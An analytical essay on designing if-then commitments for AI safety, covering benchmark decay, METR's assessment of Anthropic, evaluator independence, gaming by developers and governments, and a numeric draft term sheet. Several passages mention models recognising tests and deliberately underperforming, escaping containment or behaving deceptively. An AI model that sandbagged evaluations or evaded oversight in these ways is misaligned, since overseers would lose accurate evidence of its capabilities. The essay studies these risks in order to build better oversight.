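In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would use its veto in the UN Security Council to prevent new sanctions. The Council's Resolution 2231 solved this by making the return of sanctions the default, a mechanism that became known as the snapback. Any state still in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

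The first attempt to use the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback two years later, arguing that the UN Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this, and the Council took no action. The resolution had no rule on whether a state that left the deal would keep its right to complain.

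Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years and had enriched uranium to 60% when the deal allowed 3.67%. On 19 September, only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The right to use the snapback would have expired on 18 October, so the Europeans couldn't keep negotiating for long without losing it.

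The clause worked as intended, because no veto could stop the sanctions from returning. But Iran, Russia and China declared the move invalid, partly because, they argued, the European states had not kept their own side of the deal. A default rule can restore a legal duty without ensuring that countries comply. The clause also restored all the old UN sanctions at once, which may help explain why the Europeans waited so long.

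An AI treaty could use the same mechanism. For instance, the United States could suspend some of its chip controls in return for inspections and limits on training. The controls would resume 30 days after a complaint unless the signatories voted to keep them suspended. The treaty should specify whether a state that has left or broken the agreement can still complain. It could also start with a partial penalty, so that members wouldn't have to choose between overlooking a breach and ending the whole deal.

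The number of states needed to trigger the clause also matters. If any one of ten signatories could trigger it, and each had an independent 3% chance per year of making an unfounded complaint, the chance of the clause being triggered by unfounded complaints in a given year would be 26%. If two had to complain in the same year, that chance would fall to about 3.5%, but a victim with no allies might have no remedy.

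Restored chip controls would also work slowly, because they would stop new deliveries but leave a country with the chips it had already received. The operator of a foreign data centre could cut off a customer within hours. The penalty would therefore take effect much sooner under a treaty that offered access to monitored data centres instead of chips.

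## Disputes and gaming to expect

Most failures of contingent commitments have one of six causes. The metric disappears, the party that owes something controls the measurement, the adjudicator is weak or has a stake in the ruling, the trigger fires late or in error, one side accuses the other of not trying, or the parties rewrite the deal as the trigger gets close. In the table, "main" marks a cause that did much to decide the outcome, and "also" marks one that mattered less. The table omits the White House accord because almost nothing in it depends on an event.

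| Case | Metric disappears | Payer controls measurement | Weak or interested adjudicator | Trigger late or wrong | Accused of not trying | Deal rewritten near the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auris earn-out | Main | – | – | – | Main | – |
| Celgene payment right | – | – | – | Main | Also | – |
| Argentina's warrants | Main | Main | Also | – | – | – |
| Ukraine's warrants | – | – | – | Main | – | Also |
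| British MS drug scheme | Main | – | Main | – | – | Also |
| Credit Suisse's bonds | – | – | Also | Main | – | Also |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause | – | Also | Main | – | – | Main |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Also | Main | Also | Also | – | Main |
| Iran snapback | – | – | Also | Also | Also | – |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, Credit Suisse's regulator had no money of its own at stake, but it was part of a state whose taxpayers had just guaranteed the rescue.

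Unlike most AI safety commitments, the commercial contracts had a counterparty who lost money if the trigger did not fire and who could sue. Auris's former shareholders used a lawsuit to get Johnson & Johnson's internal documents, and Argentina's creditors won a judgment. Nobody has that position under Anthropic's policy except, to some extent, California's attorney general, who can enforce only the version in effect. Courts could also repair much of the commercial damage years later because it was financial, but a safeguard ordered five years late may be useless.

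The metrics also failed at different speeds. Argentina's old GDP series lasted about nine years after the country issued the warrants, and doubts about the MS scheme's baseline became public after seven. Auris was unlucky to lose its approval route within six months of signing, but it is becoming normal for AI tests to stay useful for only about that long.

### Tests that wear out

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026. People could solve every environment in it, while the best AI models scored under 1%. Suppose a government and a developer had signed a commitment that month triggered by a score of 50%. They could easily have disagreed by years about when a model would reach that score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% eight months after the launch.

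That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. A trigger of 50% would have fired either way, but a trigger of 80% would have fired only on the adapted setup. A company launching a product has reason to advertise the higher score. If a high score obliged it to halt or add safeguards, it would prefer the lower one and could defend that choice by saying it used the standard test.

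In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using another test, SWE-bench Verified, to measure progress. The test had been a common way to compare how well models fix faults in real software. According to the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes scores too high, and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. A trigger tied to this test could therefore have been wrong in either direction. The decision looks sound, but if OpenAI had made a commitment tied to SWE-bench Verified, it would have been discarding the metric for its own obligation. In the Auris case, by contrast, the regulator, not the buyer, closed the approval route.

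Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that developers had mostly argued their models were safe because they were not yet capable of anything very dangerous, and had pointed to tasks the models failed as evidence. That argument needs a steady supply of tasks that are too hard for the models. METR had built research tasks meant to occupy an expert for eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours. Painter expected even tests that difficult to become too easy before long, and suggested that triggers might have to use other evidence, such as how people use the models or reports of incidents.

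METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, and that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens any trigger that relies on a low score.

Tests can still be useful triggers, because a high score on a good test shows that a model can do what the test measures, however the developer obtained the score. The main danger is a commitment that treats a low score, or the lack of a usable test, as proof that no duty has arisen.

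### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast the company's own work is going, which Anthropic measures itself. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

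Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but when a number is this close to a threshold, whoever chooses the wording can make the threshold look further away than it is.

METR's own assessment shows how much the answer depends on the method. These are the estimates reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
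|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Without falsifying anything, a developer could choose a reasonable method that puts its result on whichever side of 2 it prefers. Even with an agreed method, random error would sometimes put the result on the wrong side. Suppose the errors are proportional, follow a bell curve and are as large as the interval in the second row implies. A developer whose true speed-up was 1.7 would measure 2 or more about 15% of the time, and one whose true speed-up was 2.4 would measure less than 2 about 13% of the time.

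The developer also decides which data outsiders see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Informed outsiders had underestimated the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A government that relied on public information would probably have thought the trigger was still far off.

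### How independent an evaluator can be

An outside evaluator could solve much of this problem if it were free to investigate and publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independence as including owning no shares in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

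METR did well on the financial part of that definition. It took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, only free access to AI models, which it used mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

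The complaint about social ties has some merit, but METR's reviewers did two things that an evaluator eager to please Anthropic probably would not have done. They publicly disagreed with the company about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, and they disclosed how much of their best evidence it had removed.

The complaint about authority is much stronger. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this and could not insist that the check go ahead. METR also noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. A ban on payments doesn't address pressures like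 these, because an evaluator can depend on access as much as on money.

Access in turn depends on the developer's employees. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its audit of the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's email with access it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

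OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations of its information-handling rules. It didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the attack, and it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company hasn't published enough for an outsider to judge. Developers have legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while talking to an evaluator.

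Whatever the true reason, the dismissals are likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers also wrote that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Personnel decisions can therefore weaken a commitment that relies on an evaluator, even if the commitment doesn't mention them.

In-house adjudicators are exposed to reorganisations too. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but didn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The new arrangement may work just as well, but if a contract had named the Preparedness team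 as the adjudicator, the parties could now argue about who the adjudicator is.

### Triggers that fire after the event

Credit Suisse ran out of cash while its capital ratio was still far above the trigger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research may lag in a similar way, because it measures the overall pace of AI progress, which changes only after AI has transformed researchers' work.

Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes from greater computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to contribute the remaining 27-fold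 gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra allows for algorithmic progress at two to three times its normal pace. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI hasn't sped up its growth. If labour and experiments contribute equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Her guess for the present is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

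By this estimate, AI would be making Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast by the time the company's pace of progress had doubled. Cotra calls the number very uncertain, and the model behind it is simple. But as long as computing power limits progress, overall progress does seem to speed up less than researchers do. If the feared event is AI taking over research, a trigger based on overall progress will fire when that event is well under way.

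Slow reporting adds to the lag. In early November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner recounts, and on 10 November it announced that it had. If METR is right that the models of 15 July may have crossed it, the finding could have come almost four months late. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled in that time, and it would more than triple between two risk reports six months apart.

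### Accusations of not trying

In the Auris dispute, the sellers accused Johnson & Johnson of not working hard enough to reach the trigger. In an AI safety commitment, the trigger is a dangerous capability, which the developer isn't supposed to want. The developer is therefore more likely to be accused of not looking hard enough for the capability, or of not having the safeguards ready in time.

No court has yet had to decide such a case, but the ARC-AGI-3 result shows how one could start. Changing the setup raised the score by almost 30 points. A developer that ran a safety test only on the standard setup could say it had followed the usual procedure, and a government could reply that the developer knew how to get much better performance when it wanted to.

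Preparation is just as hard to judge from outside. Painter says that if-then commitments have led companies to hire more people for security and safety, since managers can see that a lack of safeguards might delay a model. But outsiders would need to know how much a company spends on this work to tell whether it is doing its share of the preparation. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment might have provided some of that information.

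The burden of a "reasonable efforts" clause also depends on the company's size. Painter describes a concern among start-ups, where a company with fewer than 30 employees can be at the frontier of research. Such a company might have to take all its employees off their work to meet a demanding security standard. The same clause could mean a modest expense for Google and a complete halt for the start-up. An inward-facing standard, like Johnson & Johnson's, would require very little of a developer that had never taken security seriously.

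### Rewriting the deal as the trigger gets close

A party that wants to change a signed contract usually has to offer the other side something. Microsoft got rights to models built after AGI, and Ukraine's creditors got ordinary bonds for their warrants. A developer that wrote its own commitment can change it without giving anyone anything in return. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 version, complains that the company changed requirements "somewhat when inconvenient" and had basically given up on hard commitments, though it welcomes the company's honesty about doing so.

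A developer may change a rule in good faith, since it learns a great deal between writing a threshold and reaching it. The direction of the changes can help distinguish learning from evasion. A developer that is only correcting its mistakes should sometimes find that a rule was too lax and tighten it just before it applies. Anthropic's record is mixed by that standard. It applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 when it wasn't sure they were necessary, and it later gave its trust more power over outside reviews. But it loosened several requirements for its own testing and security shortly before they would have become burdensome.

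An escape clause lets a developer avoid a duty more openly, at least if using it brings unwelcome obligations. In the early proposal that Painter describes, a developer could continue past its own red line if it believed that the world was already in intolerable danger from AI and that stopping would make things worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, press for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Few companies would want to make that announcement about their own industry. In early 2025, Painter already said that these duties needed much more detail, including what would count as pressing for intervention.

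### How governments can game a commitment

Governments can benefit from delay, too. Suppose declaring a dangerous capability would do a minister 100 units of harm, through lost growth and political trouble, and would prevent an accident that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening within the year. The accident would do 2,000 units of harm to the public but only 500 to the minister, who might have left office by then or be able to blame the developer. The expected harm from waiting is 200 for the public but only 50 for the minister, which is less than the 100 from declaring, so the minister waits. American bank regulators behaved much like this during the savings and loan crisis. A government can also avoid deciding whether a capability is dangerous by not commissioning the tests that would oblige it to decide.

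A party can also redefine the trigger, and governments have unusual power to do this because they write the laws and compile the statistics. Argentina changed the base year of its GDP series at a time that saved it a payment, and Switzerland amended its emergency ordinance on the day it cancelled Credit Suisse's bonds. American officials said for years that renting out computing power wasn't an export, then issued a rule whose wording casts doubt on deals companies had made in the meantime. Each government had a respectable reason, whether better statistics, a failing bank or a loophole in export controls. That makes bad faith very hard to prove, and the London judge in Argentina's case declined to rule on it.

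A government may also use a commitment as leverage in a different dispute. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the military use of Claude, but officials responded with a label meant for suppliers that threaten national security. An official who can declare that a trigger has been met could threaten to do so during a dispute about contracts, taxes or political speech, and the threat might work without being carried out. OpenAI had similar leverage over Microsoft because it could declare AGI.

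Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full version of METR's report and everything else Anthropic knows about the pace of its research, by subpoena if necessary. That would weaken the developer's control over the measurement, but it would also give politicians confidential material about a company they might be fighting with over something else.

### Promises that companies never wrote

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay posted on an online forum, proposes that, to stop thresholds from drifting, developers should act as though they had written if-then commitments several years ago and now do what they would have promised. The essay imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developer's aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. It argues that models have since done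 all of these things or come close, so developers should pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are necessary and the companies have fully installed them.

The proposal responds to a real danger. People get used to each new capability, so a warning that would have alarmed them in 2020 can seem ordinary when it arrives. The Hugging Face attack has also strengthened the case for the proposal in one respect, because it went well beyond a toy example.

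A common reply is that people who wrote thresholds years ago knew too little to choose good ones. Some early policies, for example, treated a model's ability to spread and support itself on the internet as a main warning sign. Painter came to worry more about models that can automate AI research, because nobody could then put a reliable limit on what else they might soon be able to do. Companies that followed their early thresholds to the letter might have halted over self-replication and ignored automated AI research. The imagined agent threshold has a similar defect, because it would have stopped ordinary coding assistants, most of which turned out to be manageable.

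Another problem is that nobody signed the imagined commitment, so its author can choose the triggers in hindsight, knowing which ones have fired. A more optimistic author could invent a promise from 2020 that still requires nothing. The condition for ending the pause is also weak, because safety researchers have no membership list or voting rule and may never agree. In response to doubts about whether the triggers have fired, the essay argues that developers should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't depend on what anyone would have promised in 2020.

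If a company can say that a threshold was badly informed whenever a model reaches it, the company never has to stop. Old thresholds are therefore more useful as evidence than as binding rules. Where a company has published a threshold, as Anthropic did for self-replication, outsiders can ask what it learned between writing the rule and dropping it, and whether it would have found that evidence convincing before the rule began to constrain it.

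## A draft commitment between a developer and a government, with numbers

In the safeguard deal at the start, a safeguard costs a developer 100 and is worth 150 to a government if a dangerous capability appears. The developer puts the chance of that at 5% and the government at 40%, and the government pays with permits worth 30. Those figures assumed a trigger that never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the trigger detects the capability 80% of the time, and fires 10% of the time when the capability hasn't appeared:

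developer's expected cost = 100 × (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 13.5

government's expected benefit = 150 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 48

The developer's cost rises from 5 to 13.5 and the government's benefit falls from 60 to 48. Both still gain at a price of 30, but their joint gain drops from 55 to 34.5. False alarms account for 9.5 of the developer's 13.5 cost, so a developer that doubts the danger should bargain hardest over them.

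An imperfect trigger also doesn't resolve the original disagreement. When the trigger fires, the government will think there is an 84% chance that the capability is real (0.32 ÷ 0.38), while the developer, starting from 5%, will put it at only 30% (0.04 ÷ 0.135). The developer will therefore have to pay when it honestly believes that the alarm is probably false.

If the developer manipulates the tests so that they detect the capability only 40% of the time, the government's benefit falls to 24, less than the permits cost it. At signing, the developer expects to save only 2 by doing this. But once it privately learns that the capability exists, halving the detection rate is worth 40 to it. The contract therefore has to work even when the developer knows much more than it did at signing.

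### METR's time horizon as a metric

Suppose the dangerous capability is doing AI research with little human help. One candidate metric is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a skilled person would take, not the time the model takes. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

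The measure is a single number from an outside organisation, and it has grown steadily enough to forecast. Kinniment and colleagues measured the 3.6-month doubling time and found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But if the estimates of how long tasks take humans are wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that size would move the trigger date by about four months.

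METR also has to replace its tasks as models master them, and it labels measurements above 16 hours on its older task set as unreliable. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. For a threshold five doublings away, that change alone moves the forecast date 100 days earlier.

A contract can reduce both problems by comparing each new model with a named reference model. The trigger might be a horizon eight times that of the reference model on the same tasks. If the human completion times are all overstated by the same proportion, both horizons are overstated by that proportion too, and their ratio is still correct. When METR adopts new tasks, it can run the reference model on them too, provided the developer has kept a working copy. Argentina failed to preserve its old GDP data in this way.

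However, multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to show that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. A reference model with a horizon of several hours should avoid the problem.

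The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. If a contract didn't name the tasks, the parties could disagree by that much about when the trigger had fired. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would make the companies' figures too low.

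METR now also tests models on tasks that require judgement, a skill that matters for research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR rates newer models' work on such tasks as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

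The trigger also has to allow for delay. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. If an investigation then takes 60 days and the safeguards another 90, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in that time. To have the safeguards ready when models reached 100 hours, the trigger would have to be about 35 hours. A government that also allowed for the 2.3-fold error would want about 15 hours, which public models have already passed. The time horizon is therefore suitable for starting an investigation, but too uncertain to justify an expensive safeguard by itself.

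### The term sheet

This draft has a three-year term. A panel of three acts as adjudicator.

| Clause | Draft term | Failure it answers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The developer puts every model, including internal ones, through two tests: the time horizon, and a random sample of its own research tasks that outsiders grade. A pass on either starts an investigation. | Credit Suisse's capital ratio missed the run on the bank | More testing and some needless investigations |
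| Replacement | If a test disappears or becomes too easy, the panel picks the closest substitute within 60 days. Meanwhile it can open an investigation on other evidence. | Auris's approval route closed | The panel has more discretion |
| Adjudicator | Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the chair. An arbitration body chooses if they can't agree. | Argentina measured its own growth | Fees, and more people who know the developer's secrets |
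| Graded duties | During an investigation, no wider use of the model. If the panel confirms the capability, full safeguards. If those fail an outside test, a halt. | Celgene's holders lost everything over five weeks | More boundaries to argue about |
| Government's duties | Issue the permits in three stages, keep the developer's information confidential, and never use the trigger in another dispute. | The Pentagon's use of a security label against Anthropic | Officials lose leverage |
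| Escape clause | The panel can suspend some safeguards for 90 days if the developer proves that a rival has the same capability without comparable protection. | Anthropic could judge its own exception | The developer may have to wait while a secretive rival continues |
| Money in advance | A bank guarantees 100, which it pays to the government when the panel certifies a breach. | Auris's sellers waited nearly seven years | About 3 in bank fees |
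| Long-stop dates | If the panel hasn't ruled within 60 days, the safeguards start provisionally. The deal lapses after three years. | The MS drug scheme had no rule for an inconclusive review | Some unnecessary safeguards, and no protection after year three |
| Review | The parties meet every three months. Any loosening takes effect six months after they agree to it. | Anthropic loosened rules shortly before they would have applied | A mistaken rule lasts longer |

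The second long-stop date ends the deal instead of imposing the safeguard. If the safeguard started automatically in year three, the developer would almost certainly pay the 100, and the difference between the parties' forecasts would no longer help them agree. The 60-day limit gives the developer a reason to cooperate with the panel, but it also gives the government's appointee a reason to stall, so the chair alone should set the timetable.

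### Why the draft uses two tests and an investigation

A second test doesn't help much if the contract simply combines the two results. In the table below, each test detects the capability 80% of the time, gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and errs independently of the other. The last row adds an investigation that confirms 95% of real cases and 5% of false alarms, and costs the developer 8, including the cost of delay.

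| What imposes the safeguard | Detection | False alarms | Developer's expected cost | Government's expected benefit | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 10% | 13.50 | 48.00 | 34.50 |
| Either of two tests | 96% | 19% | 22.85 | 57.60 | 34.75 |
| Both tests | 64% | 1% | 4.15 | 38.40 | 34.25 |
| Either test, then an investigation | 91% | 1% | 7.29 | 54.72 | 47.43 |

The first three rules only trade missed detections for false alarms. The investigation recovers most of what the imperfect trigger lost, because the parties pay for the more accurate check only after a cheaper one flags a possible problem.

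*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies the same idea for customers who can't tell whether an AI provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model. The customer runs a rough check first, then uses the result to decide whether to pay for a more accurate check. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 and costs 1 to produce, but checking it costs another 1, so the customer gains nothing. If the investigation cost 80 instead of 8, the option in the last row would be worse than a single test.

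The developer should pay for the investigation, because it estimates a 23% chance that one will be needed, while the government estimates 50%. It should pay the money into a fund when it signs, so that the panel's fees never depend on its goodwill.

The tests may both be wrong for the same reason, for example if a model recognises them and deliberately underperforms. This is why the second test uses the developer's real work, and the panel can also open an investigation based on other evidence, such as an incident or records of how staff use the model.

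### What the panel needs

The panel's rulings can only be as good as the evidence it sees. Under the terms of its October assessment, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted. The draft should go further and let the developer redact only the published ruling, not the version for the panel and a few cleared officials.

Besides access, the panel needs to know what to look for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims may be premature. A panel asked whether a model is "safe" would have to invent its own standard. Under the draft, the panel answers a narrower question, whether the model can do AI research with little human help. The draft should also list the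 evidence that counts, with a few worked cases, as lawyers recommended after Auris.

The burden of proof in the escape clause adds a lot to the government's benefit. If the developer could judge its own exception, and used it in half of the cases where the panel had confirmed the capability, the benefit would fall from 54.7 to about 27, which is less than the price. If the need for proof cut the exception's use to 15% of those cases, the benefit would be about 47. Security measures against theft should stay in force throughout, because a rival's carelessness doesn't justify making the weights easier to steal.

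### Penalties that a court will enforce

A developer that conceals the capability saves the safeguard's cost of 100 if it isn't caught. If random inspections and whistleblowers expose half of such cases, the developer expects to pay half of that cost plus half of any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter concealment. If they expose only a quarter, the penalty has to exceed 300.

American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest, which leaves more room for deterrence. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces. A penalty of 100 looks defensible in the draft, since the government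 loses 150 if the capability appears and the safeguard is missing, but a court would be much more likely to reject a penalty of 300.

Saig and colleagues found that a customer could in theory push the cost of inspection towards zero by inspecting very rarely and making enormous payments depend on the result. They consider this unrealistic, and one practical obstacle is that courts dislike penalties. It is safer to increase the chance of detection, for example by paying whistleblowers. The staged permits also help, because courts are usually less suspicious of withholding a benefit that a party hasn't yet earned than of fining it for breaking a contract.

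The penalty also has to be collectable. A cash deposit of 100 that earned the developer 4% a year less than it otherwise would have would cost 12 over three years, more than the safeguard and the investigation together. A bank guarantee at 1% a year would cost 3, bringing the developer's total expected cost to about 10. The permits are worth 30, so the developer still expects to gain about 20.

### The Windfall Clause

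Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020 as a way to share the profits of very powerful AI. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a set share of world output. A threshold of 1% would now be more than $1 trillion a year.

The company pays nothing unless the windfall arrives, so the promise is easy to make, but the company might break it once the money is due. If it owed $100 billion and thought a court would make it pay only $30 billion on average, it would expect to save $70 billion by refusing. A judge asked to value the promise before any windfall had arrived might find the loss too speculative to compensate. English courts also won't order a company to perform a promise for which it received nothing in return, even if the promise is in a formal deed. The company could instead start by issuing a trust special shares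 that carry a right to profits above the threshold, so that the trust would own its claim before any windfall arrived.

The Windfall Clause would be poor payment in the safeguard deal because AI developers are usually more optimistic about AI profits than governments are. If a developer gave the windfall a 10% chance and the government gave it 1%, a promise to pay 1,000 if it happened would cost the developer 100 on average, by its own estimate, but be worth only 10 to the government. The clause makes more sense as a gift or a legal duty than as part of an exchange. It also pays out only if AI makes its developer rich, so it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroys the company.

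### Risk-priced indemnity and insurance

Liability has a similar limit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that halved the risk would save society an expected $50 billion. Because the company can't pay more than it is worth, the precaution would save it only $5 billion in expected damages. It may therefore reject the precaution if it costs $6 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A private insurer has the same problem on a larger scale, because a single disaster could exceed its capital. It could still cover smaller harms and would have a reason to inspect its customers.

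*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers a fee for each training run based on its risk. Participation would be compulsory above a threshold of training compute, which would be adjusted as algorithms improve so that it doesn't go out of date. In an invented example, if experts estimated that a run had a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage, the fee would be 20 units, and a safeguard that halved that chance would save the developer 10. By contrast, the American scheme for nuclear power multiplied a plant's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

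The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To reward honesty, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict on average that 15% of them will call a risk high, and 30% do, those who answered "high" receive a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think, so each person should expect their honest answer, rather than any other, to be more common than predicted. Most respondents would be independent experts, and a developer's answer might not count towards its own fee.

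The method might draw out private knowledge that a regulator would struggle to find. But respondents could collude, as Trout acknowledges, and frontier AI experts are a small group who often know one another. Trout would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers, but says the method needs more testing.

Fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers support. Under the standard formula, four contributions of 1 would bring a project's total to 16, while a single contribution of 4 would receive no public money. Like the draft, the scheme would have an end date or terms that gradually return the risk to the industry.

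An indemnity wouldn't suit the original safeguard deal, because the developer thinks a disaster is unlikely and would value the cover at much less than the alarmed government would expect it to cost. It fits the reversed case better, but an optimistic government might charge too little and leave taxpayers with the risk. The price should therefore be based on the survey rather than the officials' own forecast.

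No payment can compensate the dead, and Trout notes that an existential catastrophe would leave the government unable to pay as well. The draft therefore attaches its penalty to things a panel can observe before any disaster, such as a hidden test result or a missing safeguard.

### When the government makes the promise

In the reversed case, the two forecasts are swapped, and the government promises binding rules on all frontier developers. If the capability appears, the rules are worth 150 to the developer, and the government loses 100. With a single imperfect test, the developer values the promise at 48 and the government expects to lose 13.5 from it. Suppose the developer offers outside evaluators permanent access in return, at a loss of 25 to itself and a gain of 25 to the government. Overall, the developer expects to gain 23 and the government 11.5.

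The panel must be able to start an investigation without a minister's permission, because the government now gains from not investigating. If delays by officials halved the detection rate, the promise would be worth only 24 to the developer, less than the access costs it. The rules would also bind rivals that never signed the deal, so those rivals should be able to comment on the trigger before it becomes law.

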